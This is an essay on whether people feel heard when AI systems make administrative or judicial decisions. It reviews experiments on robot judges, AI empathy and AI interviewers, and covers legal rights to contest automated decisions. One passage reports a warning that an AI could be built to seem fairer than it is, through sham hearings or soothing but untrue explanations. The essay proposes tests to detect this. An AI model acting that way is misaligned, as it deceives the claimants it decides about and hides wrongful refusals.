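This result gives some support to the instrumentalist suggestion that a better refusal letter could serve the same purpose as a hearing with fewer resources. A specific reason made the treatment of the people in the letters seem fairer, even though none of them had a chance to speak. On the group-value theory, such a reason might show that they had received attention, whether from a person or a machine.

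Good explanations don't seem to make appeals redundant. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued an appeal somewhat more than an explanation, although about half of the systems they saw already explained their decisions. Yurrita and colleagues found that an appeal made the procedure seem fairer by about the same amount whether or not the bank had explained its decision.

Henning and Langenbach's letters also gave reasons that were hard to dispute, since a daycare centre either has a free place or doesn't. The roofer's letter, by contrast, would say that his records show he can do desk work, which he denies. A specific reason might make him feel that the office had taken his case seriously, or it might point him to what he sees as the office's mistake and make him want an appeal more.

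## Whether the listener has to be human

If the roofer gets a hearing or an appeal, his only listener may be an AI. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on robot judges that help show whether people would count this as being heard.

### A hearing before a robot judge

In both experiments, participants read about a man called John Smith who loses his case. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories. John wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera with a smudged lens, bail while awaiting trial on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm decided the case, and the stories presented both as highly competent.

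In some versions, John had a hearing, either in person before a human judge or by "speaking to a computer that transcribes his speech for consideration by the algorithm", which could also assess his credibility and emotions. The story included no questions or replies, so speaking to the computer may have seemed more like dictating a letter than having a conversation. Some versions also made the decision interpretable: the judge followed a flowchart, and anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered.

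Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment, with 5,086 participants, used only the bail story and was large enough to test whether a hearing raised ratings more for human judges than for AI ones. Replacing the human with an AI lowered ratings by 0.578 points on average, while a hearing raised them by 0.287 and an interpretable decision by 0.295. The table shows the average ratings with and without a hearing.

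| Judge | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI | 4.08 | 4.30 |

So people see some value in a hearing before an AI, but they still rate an AI that holds one as less fair than a human judge who doesn't (4.30 against 4.59). When both hold hearings, people rate the human judge 0.65 points higher, a gap no smaller than when neither does.

Chen and colleagues report that an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision was not rated significantly differently from a human judge who did neither. They call this algorithmic offsetting. If the benefits of a hearing and an interpretable decision simply add up, the average ratings would be about 4.43 for the AI and 4.42 for the human. The offset depends on the AI giving people more than the human judge did, since a human judge who did both would score about 5.12.

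They also conclude that a hearing helps AI judges about as much as human ones, but this is less certain. In the first experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.47 points for human judges but only 0.13 for AI judges, and the increase for AI judges could be due to chance. The second experiment found a smaller difference between human and AI judges in the same direction. Neither experiment's difference was statistically significant, but pooling the two gives a difference of about 0.17 points, which is borderline significant.

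People may value a hearing before an AI somewhat less than one before a human. The group-value theory could explain this, because a human judge belongs to the community whose respect people want and an AI doesn't. An instrumentalist could instead say that people doubt the AI will make good use of what they tell it.

People didn't clearly mind an AI judge more when the decision called for moral judgement. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but the differences between these gaps could be due to chance.

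### What people think the machine lacks

To find out why people saw the AI judge as less fair, Chen and colleagues also asked participants in the bail experiment what they believed about the judge. They then estimated how much of the gap in perceived fairness each belief explained.

| Belief | Share of the gap it explained |
|---|---|
| The judge's decisions are accurate | 29.3% |
| The judge considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
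| The judge understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues infer that people mostly doubt the AI's competence, so the gap could shrink or even reverse as AI proves more accurate. This is encouraging for people who think good outcomes are enough. But participants doubted the AI's accuracy even though the story described it as very accurate, so an office may need to do more than publish a low error rate.

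The 2% figure means that people's lower fairness ratings for the AI didn't come from a belief that it gave John less opportunity to speak. Voice did matter, since a hearing raised the ratings for both kinds of judge. But people may still have thought the AI would do less with what John said. Believing that the judge considered all the relevant facts is close to what many people mean by being heard. If the AI read the roofer's letter and ignored his point about a full working week, he could fairly complain that it hadn't considered everything relevant, even though he had an opportunity to speak.

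The percentages also depend on the strong assumption that no other attitude affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but someone who dislikes computers might rate the AI low on every question.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the courtroom. They asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's output determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged suspicious properties and a civil servant decided whether to send a letter. Participants rated the version with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale.

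They also rated the arrangement with a civil servant higher on ability, integrity and goodwill. Fairness ratings rose with perceived ability and integrity, but goodwill made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the other two. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average goodwill rating was −0.49 with a civil servant deciding and −1.68 with the AI alone. People apparently preferred the civil servant even though they didn't find the city especially caring.

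Before the experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes. One wanted a civil servant involved so that owners would have "a chance to at least defend and argue". Another wanted to talk to someone "that can understand what I'm afraid of". An AI that reads arguments and replies to them could largely meet the first request. The second is harder, because this owner may want a listener who knows what fear is like.

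### A human who decides and a human who signs

The civil servant in the holiday-rental experiment made the final decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this may explain why involving a human made a difference there but not in the story of Kim's loan, where the bank employee only checked uncertain cases. The strong preference for human decisions in the hiring experiment fits this explanation.

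People may value having a human decision-maker even when that person does little to examine the case. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final word. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal.

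Other studies had similar results. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 264 people that decisions by a human and an AI together seemed about as fair as decisions by a human alone. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) asked about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated full automation least fair and a human who used the AI's prediction as one more piece of information fairest, so they gave some credit for serious human involvement. But they cared little whether a human did all the work or usually just followed the machine.

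These results suggest that people look for a human with the authority to decide, and pay much less attention to how hard that person works. This makes human-washing easy. If an official signed every refusal after a glance, the benefits office might seem as fair as it did when officials handled every claim, but the wrong refusals would stand and the roofer's argument would still not be considered.

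Participants may have reasonably assumed that even a quick look would catch glaring mistakes, and sometimes it would. But they knew from the story how brief the review was, whereas a real claimant usually sees only a name at the bottom of a letter. Claimants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked their claims.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that adding a human reviewer closed the gap between human and robot courts completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. An earlier summary of the research, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), reported that the gap itself was smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

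People who expect worse treatment from human judges may see less protection in having one. An experiment by Miller and Keiser, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, offers some support. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that Black people were underrepresented in the local police. If an official humiliated the roofer at his last interview, he might prefer the AI too.

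### Feeling heard by an AI

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, studied whether people feel that an AI has listened to them, which fairness ratings don't show. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from either a human or an AI. The researchers also varied whether participants were told the reply came from a human or an AI. According to a summary by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, the AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but people rated replies more highly when they thought a human had written them.

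The two effects roughly cancel out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people in that study who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and AI. An office that discloses its use of AI might therefore lose the advantage of the AI's better writing but still do no worse than a human correspondent.

Having a human sign the AI's letters may do less to make them feel personal than to make the decisions seem fair. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or both. They found the advice labelled as a doctor's more empathetic than the rest, but rated advice labelled as coming from both no more empathetic than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. Wenger and colleagues also describe an experiment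 in which people found supposedly human replies less empathetic the more they suspected that an AI had edited them.

People may also avoid an AI that would make them feel heard. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between a deck of cards with human replies and one with AI replies. In the first three studies, participants imagined distressing or happy events. In the fourth, they sought replies about their own lives. They chose human replies more often, but rated the AI replies they chose more highly, including for making them feel heard.

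People chose the source, so those who picked the AI may have been more inclined to like what it wrote. The standard of the human replies also varied. Undergraduate research assistants wrote them in the first two studies, while the third used replies selected for their quality, some written by trained crisis responders.

These studies have a more basic limitation for the benefits office. People in them asked only for sympathy, so the AI never had to refuse a claim. If the office's AI told the roofer how exhausting his back pain must be and then turned him down in the next paragraph, he might be angrier than if it had left out the sympathy.

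### Having one's reasons weighed

Feeling heard is different from having your reasons weighed. The roofer might receive a warm reply from an AI that gave his statement no weight. Or he might receive two curt lines from an AI that had carefully considered his argument about a full working week and found a good reason to reject it. He would probably feel more heard in the first case, but he would have taken part in the decision, in Fuller's sense, only in the second.

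Chen and colleagues warn that someone could design an AI to seem fairer than it is, for example by holding long hearings that never affect the result or giving soothing but untrue explanations. This would be much like human-washing, except that the sham would be the hearing rather than the human reviewer.

An office can adapt Volokh's test for bias to check whether what people say affects its AI's decisions. Suppose it collects 200 old refusals that were wrong because the medical records lacked an important fact. It gives the AI each file twice, once with a statement that supplies the fact and once without. If the AI grants 160 of the claims with the statement and none without it, what claimants write affects the outcome. If it refuses every claim both times, the invitation to write is a sham, even if claimants are satisfied with it.

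The office could also present the same facts twice, once in plain prose and once in polished prose, to check that the AI isn't just rewarding good writing. Such tests are unreliable with humans, so it may be easier to show that an AI listens than to show that an official does.

Some people will object that an AI can pass such tests without listening, because it processes words without understanding them. Chen and colleagues discuss this objection, noting that in earlier research, adding irrelevant, ungrammatical text to a passage cut some programs' accuracy at answering questions about it from over 75% to 7%. A system that fragile shouldn't decide anyone's benefits. But the objection is harder to apply to a system that reliably picks out the relevant argument, changes its decision when the argument is good, and explains what is wrong with it when it isn't. It is unclear why what goes on inside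 such a system should matter to Fuller, who wanted decisions to respond to reasons. It might matter more to Waldron, if respecting someone requires a mind. The argument from reciprocity is unaffected, because it concerns who may judge whom, not how well the judge listens.

### AI interviewers and arbitrators

In most of these experiments, people imagined dealing with an AI, but many job applicants have now spoken to one. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

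According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), using AI instead of human recruiters to interview applicants led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting jobs and 17% more staying for at least 30 days. Applicants rated the interviews and the recruiters about equally well in both cases.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants picked the AI when they had a choice. They may have done so mainly because they could book AI interviews sooner. They found the AI noticeably less natural, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Still, their preference contrasts with the choices people made in Wenger and colleagues' studies. Perhaps people want a human when they need comfort but are happy to give the facts to a machine.

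The AI may also have been better at getting those facts. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that its interviews were more consistent than the human ones but still adapted to each applicant, and that this was associated with collecting more information relevant to hiring. This is evidence that voice has instrumental value. An AI interviewer could ask the roofer how long he can sit before the pain starts and how often he has to lie down, questions that were not on his application form.

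The conversation may be important. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit answers to an online platform without interacting with an interviewer. These applicants can speak, but they get no follow-up questions when an answer is unclear.

The recruitment experiment separates the two meanings of "human voice", because applicants spoke to a machine and humans weighed what they said. It suggests that an AI can listen well on a human's behalf. It doesn't show that applicants would have been as content if the AI had also rejected them. Reviewing the AI's interviews took recruiters about twice as long, according to eWeek, so an office that copied this arrangement might be tempted to skimp on the human review.

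The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is closer to a machine that both listens and decides, although a human arbitrator reviews its draft ruling. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel an arbitrator hasn't properly understood their evidence or arguments. Parties can comment on the AI's summaries, a chance few human judges offer, so they can see whether the AI has understood them. But an accurate summary doesn't prove that the AI will give their arguments any weight.

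The system handles only disputes that the parties can argue on paper, which excludes cases that depend on witness testimony or on whether someone is telling the truth. The roofer's claim might not qualify, because so much depends on whether to believe him about his pain. Both sides must also agree to use the AI, and partly for that reason it had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel (2026), another law firm. Nobody had yet lost a case before it, so there was no evidence on whether the losing side would feel heard.

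## What feelings of fairness can show about legitimacy

Tom Tyler has spent decades studying why people accept the decisions of police and courts. But according to MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), Tyler wrote in 2003 that his psychological model doesn't address whether people ought to accept those decisions.

The experiments on voice have the same limit. We can't infer what the benefits office owes claimants from their ratings without a further premise. That premise could be that belief in an authority helps make it legitimate, that people's preferences reveal their interests, that ignoring someone is an insult wherever people understand it as one, or that people who feel fairly treated obey the law.

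### Whether belief makes an authority legitimate

The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy largely as a matter of belief. In Abiri's summary, Weber thought modern legal government depends on people believing that its rule-bound institutions are proper. If legitimacy is only this belief, surveys measure it directly, and an office can become more legitimate just by improving its ratings.

The political theorist David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that equating legitimacy with people's belief in it would make legitimacy a matter of good public relations. On his account, legitimate power must be justifiable in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it to be legitimate. It must also follow established rules, and people must show their consent through actions such as voting.

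Weber's and Beetham's accounts differ on an office that invites statements from claimants and deletes them unread. On Weber's account, the office is legitimate as long as claimants think well of it. On Beetham's, it is not legitimate if claimants believe that nobody should lose their livelihood until someone has considered their side. Surveys can show that claimants hold this standard, but someone has to inspect the office to find out whether it meets the standard.

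Beetham's account still doesn't establish normative legitimacy, because a whole society can hold unjust beliefs. If nearly everyone thought that people with bad backs were lazy, an office could use that belief to justify refusing them all. Belief may still matter, since an authority that nobody accepts can't do much good, but this makes acceptance at most one condition of legitimacy.

### What people would choose

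In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to reduce the load on its courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to simple arbitration hearings. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, reports that it drew in many people who would otherwise have settled privately, and the private settlement rate fell from 92% to 45%. When researchers asked people about their motives, they rated the chance to "tell my side of the story" highest, above winning or keeping costs down.

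If people want a hearing this much, it is probably good for them in some way, which gives authorities some reason to provide one. But the New Jersey hearings also produced a verdict, so people may have wanted a neutral decision as well as a chance to speak.

People can also judge procedures differently once they know the outcome. MacCoun describes a 1999 study by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people initially preferred whichever procedure seemed likely to get them the best outcome. After learning the outcome, they judged procedures by how well they had been treated. The later view might reflect experience, or people might be making the best of a result they can't change.

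Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, a critique of police reform, points out that people may respond to something without valuing it for itself. He cites later work by Lind suggesting that people who can't tell whether a decision is fair use respectful treatment as a clue. Suppose half of all benefits offices decide carefully, and that 80% of the careful offices are courteous but only 20% of the careless ones. The chance that a courteous office is careful is then:

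**(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%**

If the careless offices then train their staff to be just as courteous, the chance that a courteous office is careful falls to 50%. Claimants want careful decisions, and they can no longer use courtesy to tell which offices make them. Those who don't know about the training will keep trusting courteous offices too much.

Preferences are therefore better evidence of people's interests when people know what they are getting. Even then, an interest isn't automatically a right, just as claimants' wish for larger payments or shorter forms doesn't by itself entitle them to either. A survey can't settle whether the office owes claimants a hearing, because that depends on whether their interest in one is important enough to justify the burden of providing it.

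### What silence means

Members of the Los Angeles City Council once visibly ignored a lawyer's presentation and then ruled against the lawyer's client, a strip club owner. According to MacCoun, an appeals court held that the city's residents have a right to "courteous treatment".

The insult depended on a social convention. Ignoring a speaker at a formal hearing tells them that their case doesn't matter, while sending a tax bill without an interview tells the taxpayer nothing of the kind. This suggests another way to connect attitudes to duties:

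1. An authority should not treat people as though their views count for nothing.
2. In this society, refusing a serious claim without asking for the person's side treats them that way.
3. The authority should therefore ask.

Surveys can't establish the first step, which is moral, but they can provide evidence for the second. This is probably the most promising use of the research, because feelings only have to help show what the duty involves in a particular place, not create the duty.

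It would need somewhat different surveys, however, because a fairness rating doesn't measure what people take silence to mean. Researchers could show people the roofer's refusal letter, vary whether the office interviews other claimants, and ask what the letter implies about his standing. If the AI interviews nobody, people might take its silence to mean only that the office is saving money. In the creativity contest run by Hildreth and colleagues, people felt less valued when they learned that others normally got a say and they didn't.

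People can also get used to being insulted. MacCoun reviews research on system justification, the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair even when they hurt you. In some studies, disadvantaged people readily accepted almost empty explanations for their position. If officials have ignored the roofer all his life, he may not take offence when the AI does too. We might learn more by asking whether a surgeon with the same injury would put up with it.

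### Whether fair treatment makes people comply

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler argues that people who feel fairly treated come to see the authorities as legitimate, and then obey the law even when they are unlikely to be punished for breaking it. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, likewise argue that regulation depends largely on people's willingness to consent and cooperate. If so, any authority that ought to govern effectively has a practical reason to hear people.

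Tyler followed residents of the Chicago area over time. Their opinions of the police and courts predicted their later compliance better than their compliance predicted their later opinions, which suggests that the opinions came first. MacCoun describes a study of federal litigants who could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Acceptance was more strongly linked to perceived fairness than to the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20).

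Accepting a decision is different from obeying the law. In a Californian survey by Tyler and Huo, trust in the authorities was more strongly associated with accepting their decisions (coefficient 0.46) than with obeying the law (0.12).

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that such associations don't show that fair treatment causes compliance, because people who respect the law may view the police more favorably. They reached much the same conclusion in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), after reviewing newer studies. They added that opinions of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, so a few respectful encounters may not change them much.

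Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments in other fields support the theory. Thacher partly accepts this, but notes that repeated dealings are more common with an employer than with the police. The Council on Criminal Justice is more positive, saying that rigorous experiments have found a causal link between fair treatment and police legitimacy. But it also reports research in which people with a very low opinion of the police said they mostly obeyed the law. The link from legitimacy to obedience therefore looks weaker than the link from fair treatment to legitimacy.

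A large trial casts doubt on both links. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, studied 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 28 officers either to a five-day course, which included giving people a voice, or to a half-day briefing without that material. Observers rode along with the officers without knowing which of them had taken the course.

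| Measure | Result for the officers who took the course, or their streets |
|---|---|
| Giving people a voice | Higher by 0.39 standard deviations |
| Arrests | Over 60% fewer |
| Recorded crime incidents | 14% fewer |
| Residents' calls about crime | 9% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Residents' belief in police legitimacy | No significant difference |

Officers listened more and recorded crime fell, but residents didn't see the police as more legitimate. If the course reduced crime, it may have done so without changing residents' views of the police. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings don't support Tyler's account of how fair policing works. However, other officers still did roughly half the policing on these streets, which may have hidden an effect on residents' opinions. Fewer arrests could also have lowered the number of recorded crimes, although the fall was larger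 than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway.

In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop. Those who read about better treatment saw the police as more legitimate but were not significantly more willing to comply. Follow-up tests suggested that the story may also have affected opinions in unintended ways.

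On this evidence, an office shouldn't count on hearings to make people more obedient. Even if hearings did have that effect, it would be a poor explanation of why the office owes the roofer one. By that reasoning, he would have no claim to a hearing if he was going to cooperate anyway, and a troublemaker would have a stronger claim. And if the refusal is wrong, it isn't good that he accepts it.

### Hearings that pacify

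MacCoun describes lawyers who settled an injury case in front of a judge, without their clients present. The plaintiff wanted her day in court, so her lawyer feared she would reject the deal. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story, then agreed to the settlement.

The judge used the hearing to win her consent to a deal the lawyers had already made. If she thought her testimony might affect the terms, the judge took advantage of her mistake, even if she was satisfied and the settlement was a good one. There is much less to object to if she knew her testimony couldn't change the terms and still wanted to speak.

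Ronald Cohen raised a similar worry about workplaces in 1985. Employers and employees have conflicting interests, so an employer may offer a limited say as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Critics describe the result as false consciousness, a Marxist term for a mistaken view of society that leads people to accept arrangements that harm them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley saw this danger in their own experiment. Speaking too late to change the decision raised students' fairness ratings even when the experimenter was open about this, so a decision-maker who hid it might get an even larger effect.

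Honesty may not prevent the problem either, since people can be told that their words won't matter and still feel that they might, as those students apparently did.

Scholars can seem arrogant when they tell people they are wrong to feel fairly treated. To avoid this, MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. Suppose 80% of claimants think a good statement could change the AI's decision, but tests on old files show that good statements do so only 2% of the time. Scholars can then show that the claimants are wrong about a fact without telling them what to value.

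Police in Chicago put the psychology into practice under their superintendent, Garry McCarthy. He wanted officers to treat pedestrians they stopped respectfully and explain the stop, which he called "selling" it. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. Thacher cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union suggesting that nearly half of the stop records did not show reasonable suspicion, the legal ground for a stop. Explaining a stop politely is better than doing it rudely, but it doesn't justify a stop the police shouldn't have made.

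In the benefits office, a soothing but useless hearing could also hide mistakes. On the earlier figures, 600 of the 1,500 people who are wrongly refused benefits challenge the decision, and the office corrects half of those mistakes. If a pleasant conversation persuaded half of the 600 not to appeal, the office would correct 150 mistakes instead of 300. Its ratings would rise and its appeals would fall, so the change would look like a success.

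People can also rate a just procedure as very unfair. Many white Southerners thought it outrageous when US courts ordered schools to desegregate in the 1950s, and the courts were right. People might also rate the benefits office as less fair when an AI weighs every statement than when an official signs refusals after a glance, because they readily give credit for human review even when it is nominal.

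Ratings are more useful as a warning. If many claimants say they had no chance to explain themselves, the office should find out why.

### What each position can take from this

People who think a say is owed whatever the outcome can cite the research as evidence that being ignored is widely understood as disrespect. The research doesn't prove that disrespect is wrong, and Waldron's dignity argument doesn't rely on survey evidence. They also have to reject much of what counts as success in the experiments, because they believe a sham hearing is a further wrong even if it raises fairness ratings.

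Those who think a right to challenge is enough should be the most worried about pacification, because their system depends on people noticing mistakes and complaining about them. They can cite the research to show that people won't use a channel they distrust, but they also need claimants' trust to depend on how well the channel works.

Instrumentalists can count feeling respected as another good outcome. Nagin and Telep say that fair treatment by the police has social value regardless of its effect on crime, but that its benefits remain to be demonstrated. On the earlier figures, a $100 hearing produces a net loss of $50 when only 1% of refusals are wrong. If each claimant's feeling of being respected is worth $60, the same hearing produces a net gain of $10.

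But suppose a $20 phone call from a friendly official with no power over the decision would produce the same feeling. The call would have a net gain of $40, so someone who counts only feelings and corrected mistakes should prefer it, at least while claimants don't find out. Defenders of dignity would say the call deceives claimants about whether anyone is considering their case. Counting feelings therefore doesn't settle the original dispute.

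An instrumentalist could instead say that the valuable outcome is being respected, whether or not the person feels it. The genuine hearing would then keep its $60, but the phone call would lose it. An instrumentalist who says this accepts most of the other side's position, because they agree that being heard matters apart from both the decision and the claimant's feelings. The main difference left is that they call it an outcome.

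An instrumentalist and someone who thinks the office owes the roofer a hearing would still disagree about trade-offs. If cancelling his hearing would make possible equally valuable hearings for two other people, the instrumentalist would cancel it. The other could reply that the office would still wrong the roofer, even if those two people were better off.

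## How to design a right to challenge an AI's decision

At its current error rate, the benefits office has some reason under all three positions to let the roofer challenge his refusal. But the right is of use to him only if he learns that an AI refused him, finds out why, sees the evidence, answers it, and reaches a reviewer who can overturn the decision. If he wins, the office has to pay him and fix whatever went wrong. An office can make the right worthless by failing at any one of these points.

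### What the law provides

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as one example. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law authorising the benefits office's AI would have to include its own suitable safeguards. Because the AI reads medical records, the office would also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

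In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case. Without any human involvement, Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The violations ran from 2018 to 2022, according to AJC's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Uber says it dropped these policies years ago and will appeal. The fine may deter other companies, but it came at least four years too late to help a driver who couldn't pay the rent.

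Article 22 has an odd gap because it applies only to decisions made "solely" by machine. A person loses the right to contest under it once a human takes a real part in the decision. European regulators have said that a token review doesn't count as taking part. But if an official seriously considered the AI's advice and then wrongly refused the roofer, the roofer would have to look for a right of appeal in some other law.

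The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Rijo explains that UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions if there are safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records. Under the new Article 22C, the safeguards must give people information about the decision and ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation, which Brandes quotes as covering the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". An explanation may help someone prepare a challenge, but Article 86 doesn't itself require anyone to reconsider the decision.

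Colorado's new law avoids the gap in Article 22. It covers systems that materially influence a decision, even if a human makes it, and it extends to public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). After a bad result, people can have inaccurate data corrected. They can also get a human review, but only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

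California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Businesses must let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for systems used only to assess how well someone would perform in a job or course, if the systems work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. For those systems, California comes close to accepting that good outcomes are enough.

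### Telling people what happened

The Dutch authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about its automated decisions, AJC reports. People are unlikely to challenge an automated decision if they don't know it was automated.

An office can tell people that it uses AI before a decision, afterwards, or both. California requires a detailed notice before a business uses the system. Colorado accepts a prominent public notice beforehand but requires a fuller one after a decision against the person. The later notice is more useful to the roofer, because he has no other benefits office to go to and may have forgotten a notice he saw when he applied by the time he is refused.

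The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) described in unusual detail how such a right should work. The department revised the draft before adopting final rules in November, but it is still a useful list of design choices. It gave organisations 30 days after a decision to send a plain-language notice, through two different channels if they had two.

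An office can follow such rules and still leave people uninformed. To check, it could phone 100 people whose claims it has refused and ask whether they know that an AI made the decision and how to challenge it. If only 30 know, the notice isn't working. The office should also start the appeal period only when claimants have received the reasons and the evidence, so that slow replies don't reduce the time they have to appeal.

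### Reasons that someone can dispute

Under the August draft, an organisation could not explain a refusal just by saying that it followed from internal policies. But "the applicant's health condition information" counted as a specific enough reason. The roofer would learn nothing from that, since he already knows that a disability office looked at his health.

In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on a later draft, Kerry Thornhill shows how a specific explanation helps someone challenge a decision. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If the letter instead says that the employer's records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, the applicant can check those records or question how the employer applied the requirement.

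The roofer's letter might say: "You told the clinic in March that you can sit for two hours. We treat anyone who can sit for two hours as able to do desk work." He could answer that he had taken strong painkillers that day, or that two hours is not a working day.

The explanation also has to give the real reason for the decision. In a February 2025 ruling about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, the EU's highest court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo adds that an organisation claiming a trade secret must submit that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

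This matters more now that AI can write a convincing reason for almost any decision. The office can test a letter by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the office changes the roofer's file to say he can sit for only ten minutes, and the AI still refuses him. Then the letter either gave the wrong reason or left out another one that was enough by itself. Either way, the roofer would have wasted his appeal on a point that couldn't win it.

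### Access to the evidence

*Beyond Explanation* examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing and government benefits. 120 of them had ended. The study counts a case as successful if it led to a win in court, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Could the person's side get evidence about the system? | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
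|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, at least in part | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| No | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Detailed explanations made little difference. Among people with access to evidence, 34 of 36 succeeded with a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 succeeded with no explanation. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

The gap between 93% and 9% greatly exaggerates what evidence would do for a typical claimant. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may be readier to order disclosure in strong cases, and claimants had no access in only 11 of the completed cases. The coding also favours the result. One researcher classified all the cases and, when in doubt, counted a person as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with good cases are more likely to be able to do. *Beyond Explanation* accepts that selection probably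 accounts for much of the pattern and doesn't claim that access causes success. These were also lawsuits and regulatory actions, so we can learn little from them about how often ordinary appeals to an agency succeed.

The argument for access doesn't depend much on those figures. If the AI relied on a clinic note that belongs to another patient, the roofer can't point this out without seeing the note. The August draft would have given people all the data about them used in a decision, and any resulting score. If an organisation had got a fact from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word would have been enough to show it was inaccurate.

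In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to disclosing scores, arguing that people could use them to work out how a company's model operates, which would help competitors and fraudsters. This objection is reasonable for a bank's fraud detector but weaker for a benefits office, which has no competitors and applies rules that ought to be public anyway.

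*Beyond Explanation* goes further and proposes letting people test the system themselves. In its main example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. She still doesn't know how the model works, but now the employer has to explain why her graduation year matters. People would get up to 50 tries on the same version of the model that decided their case.

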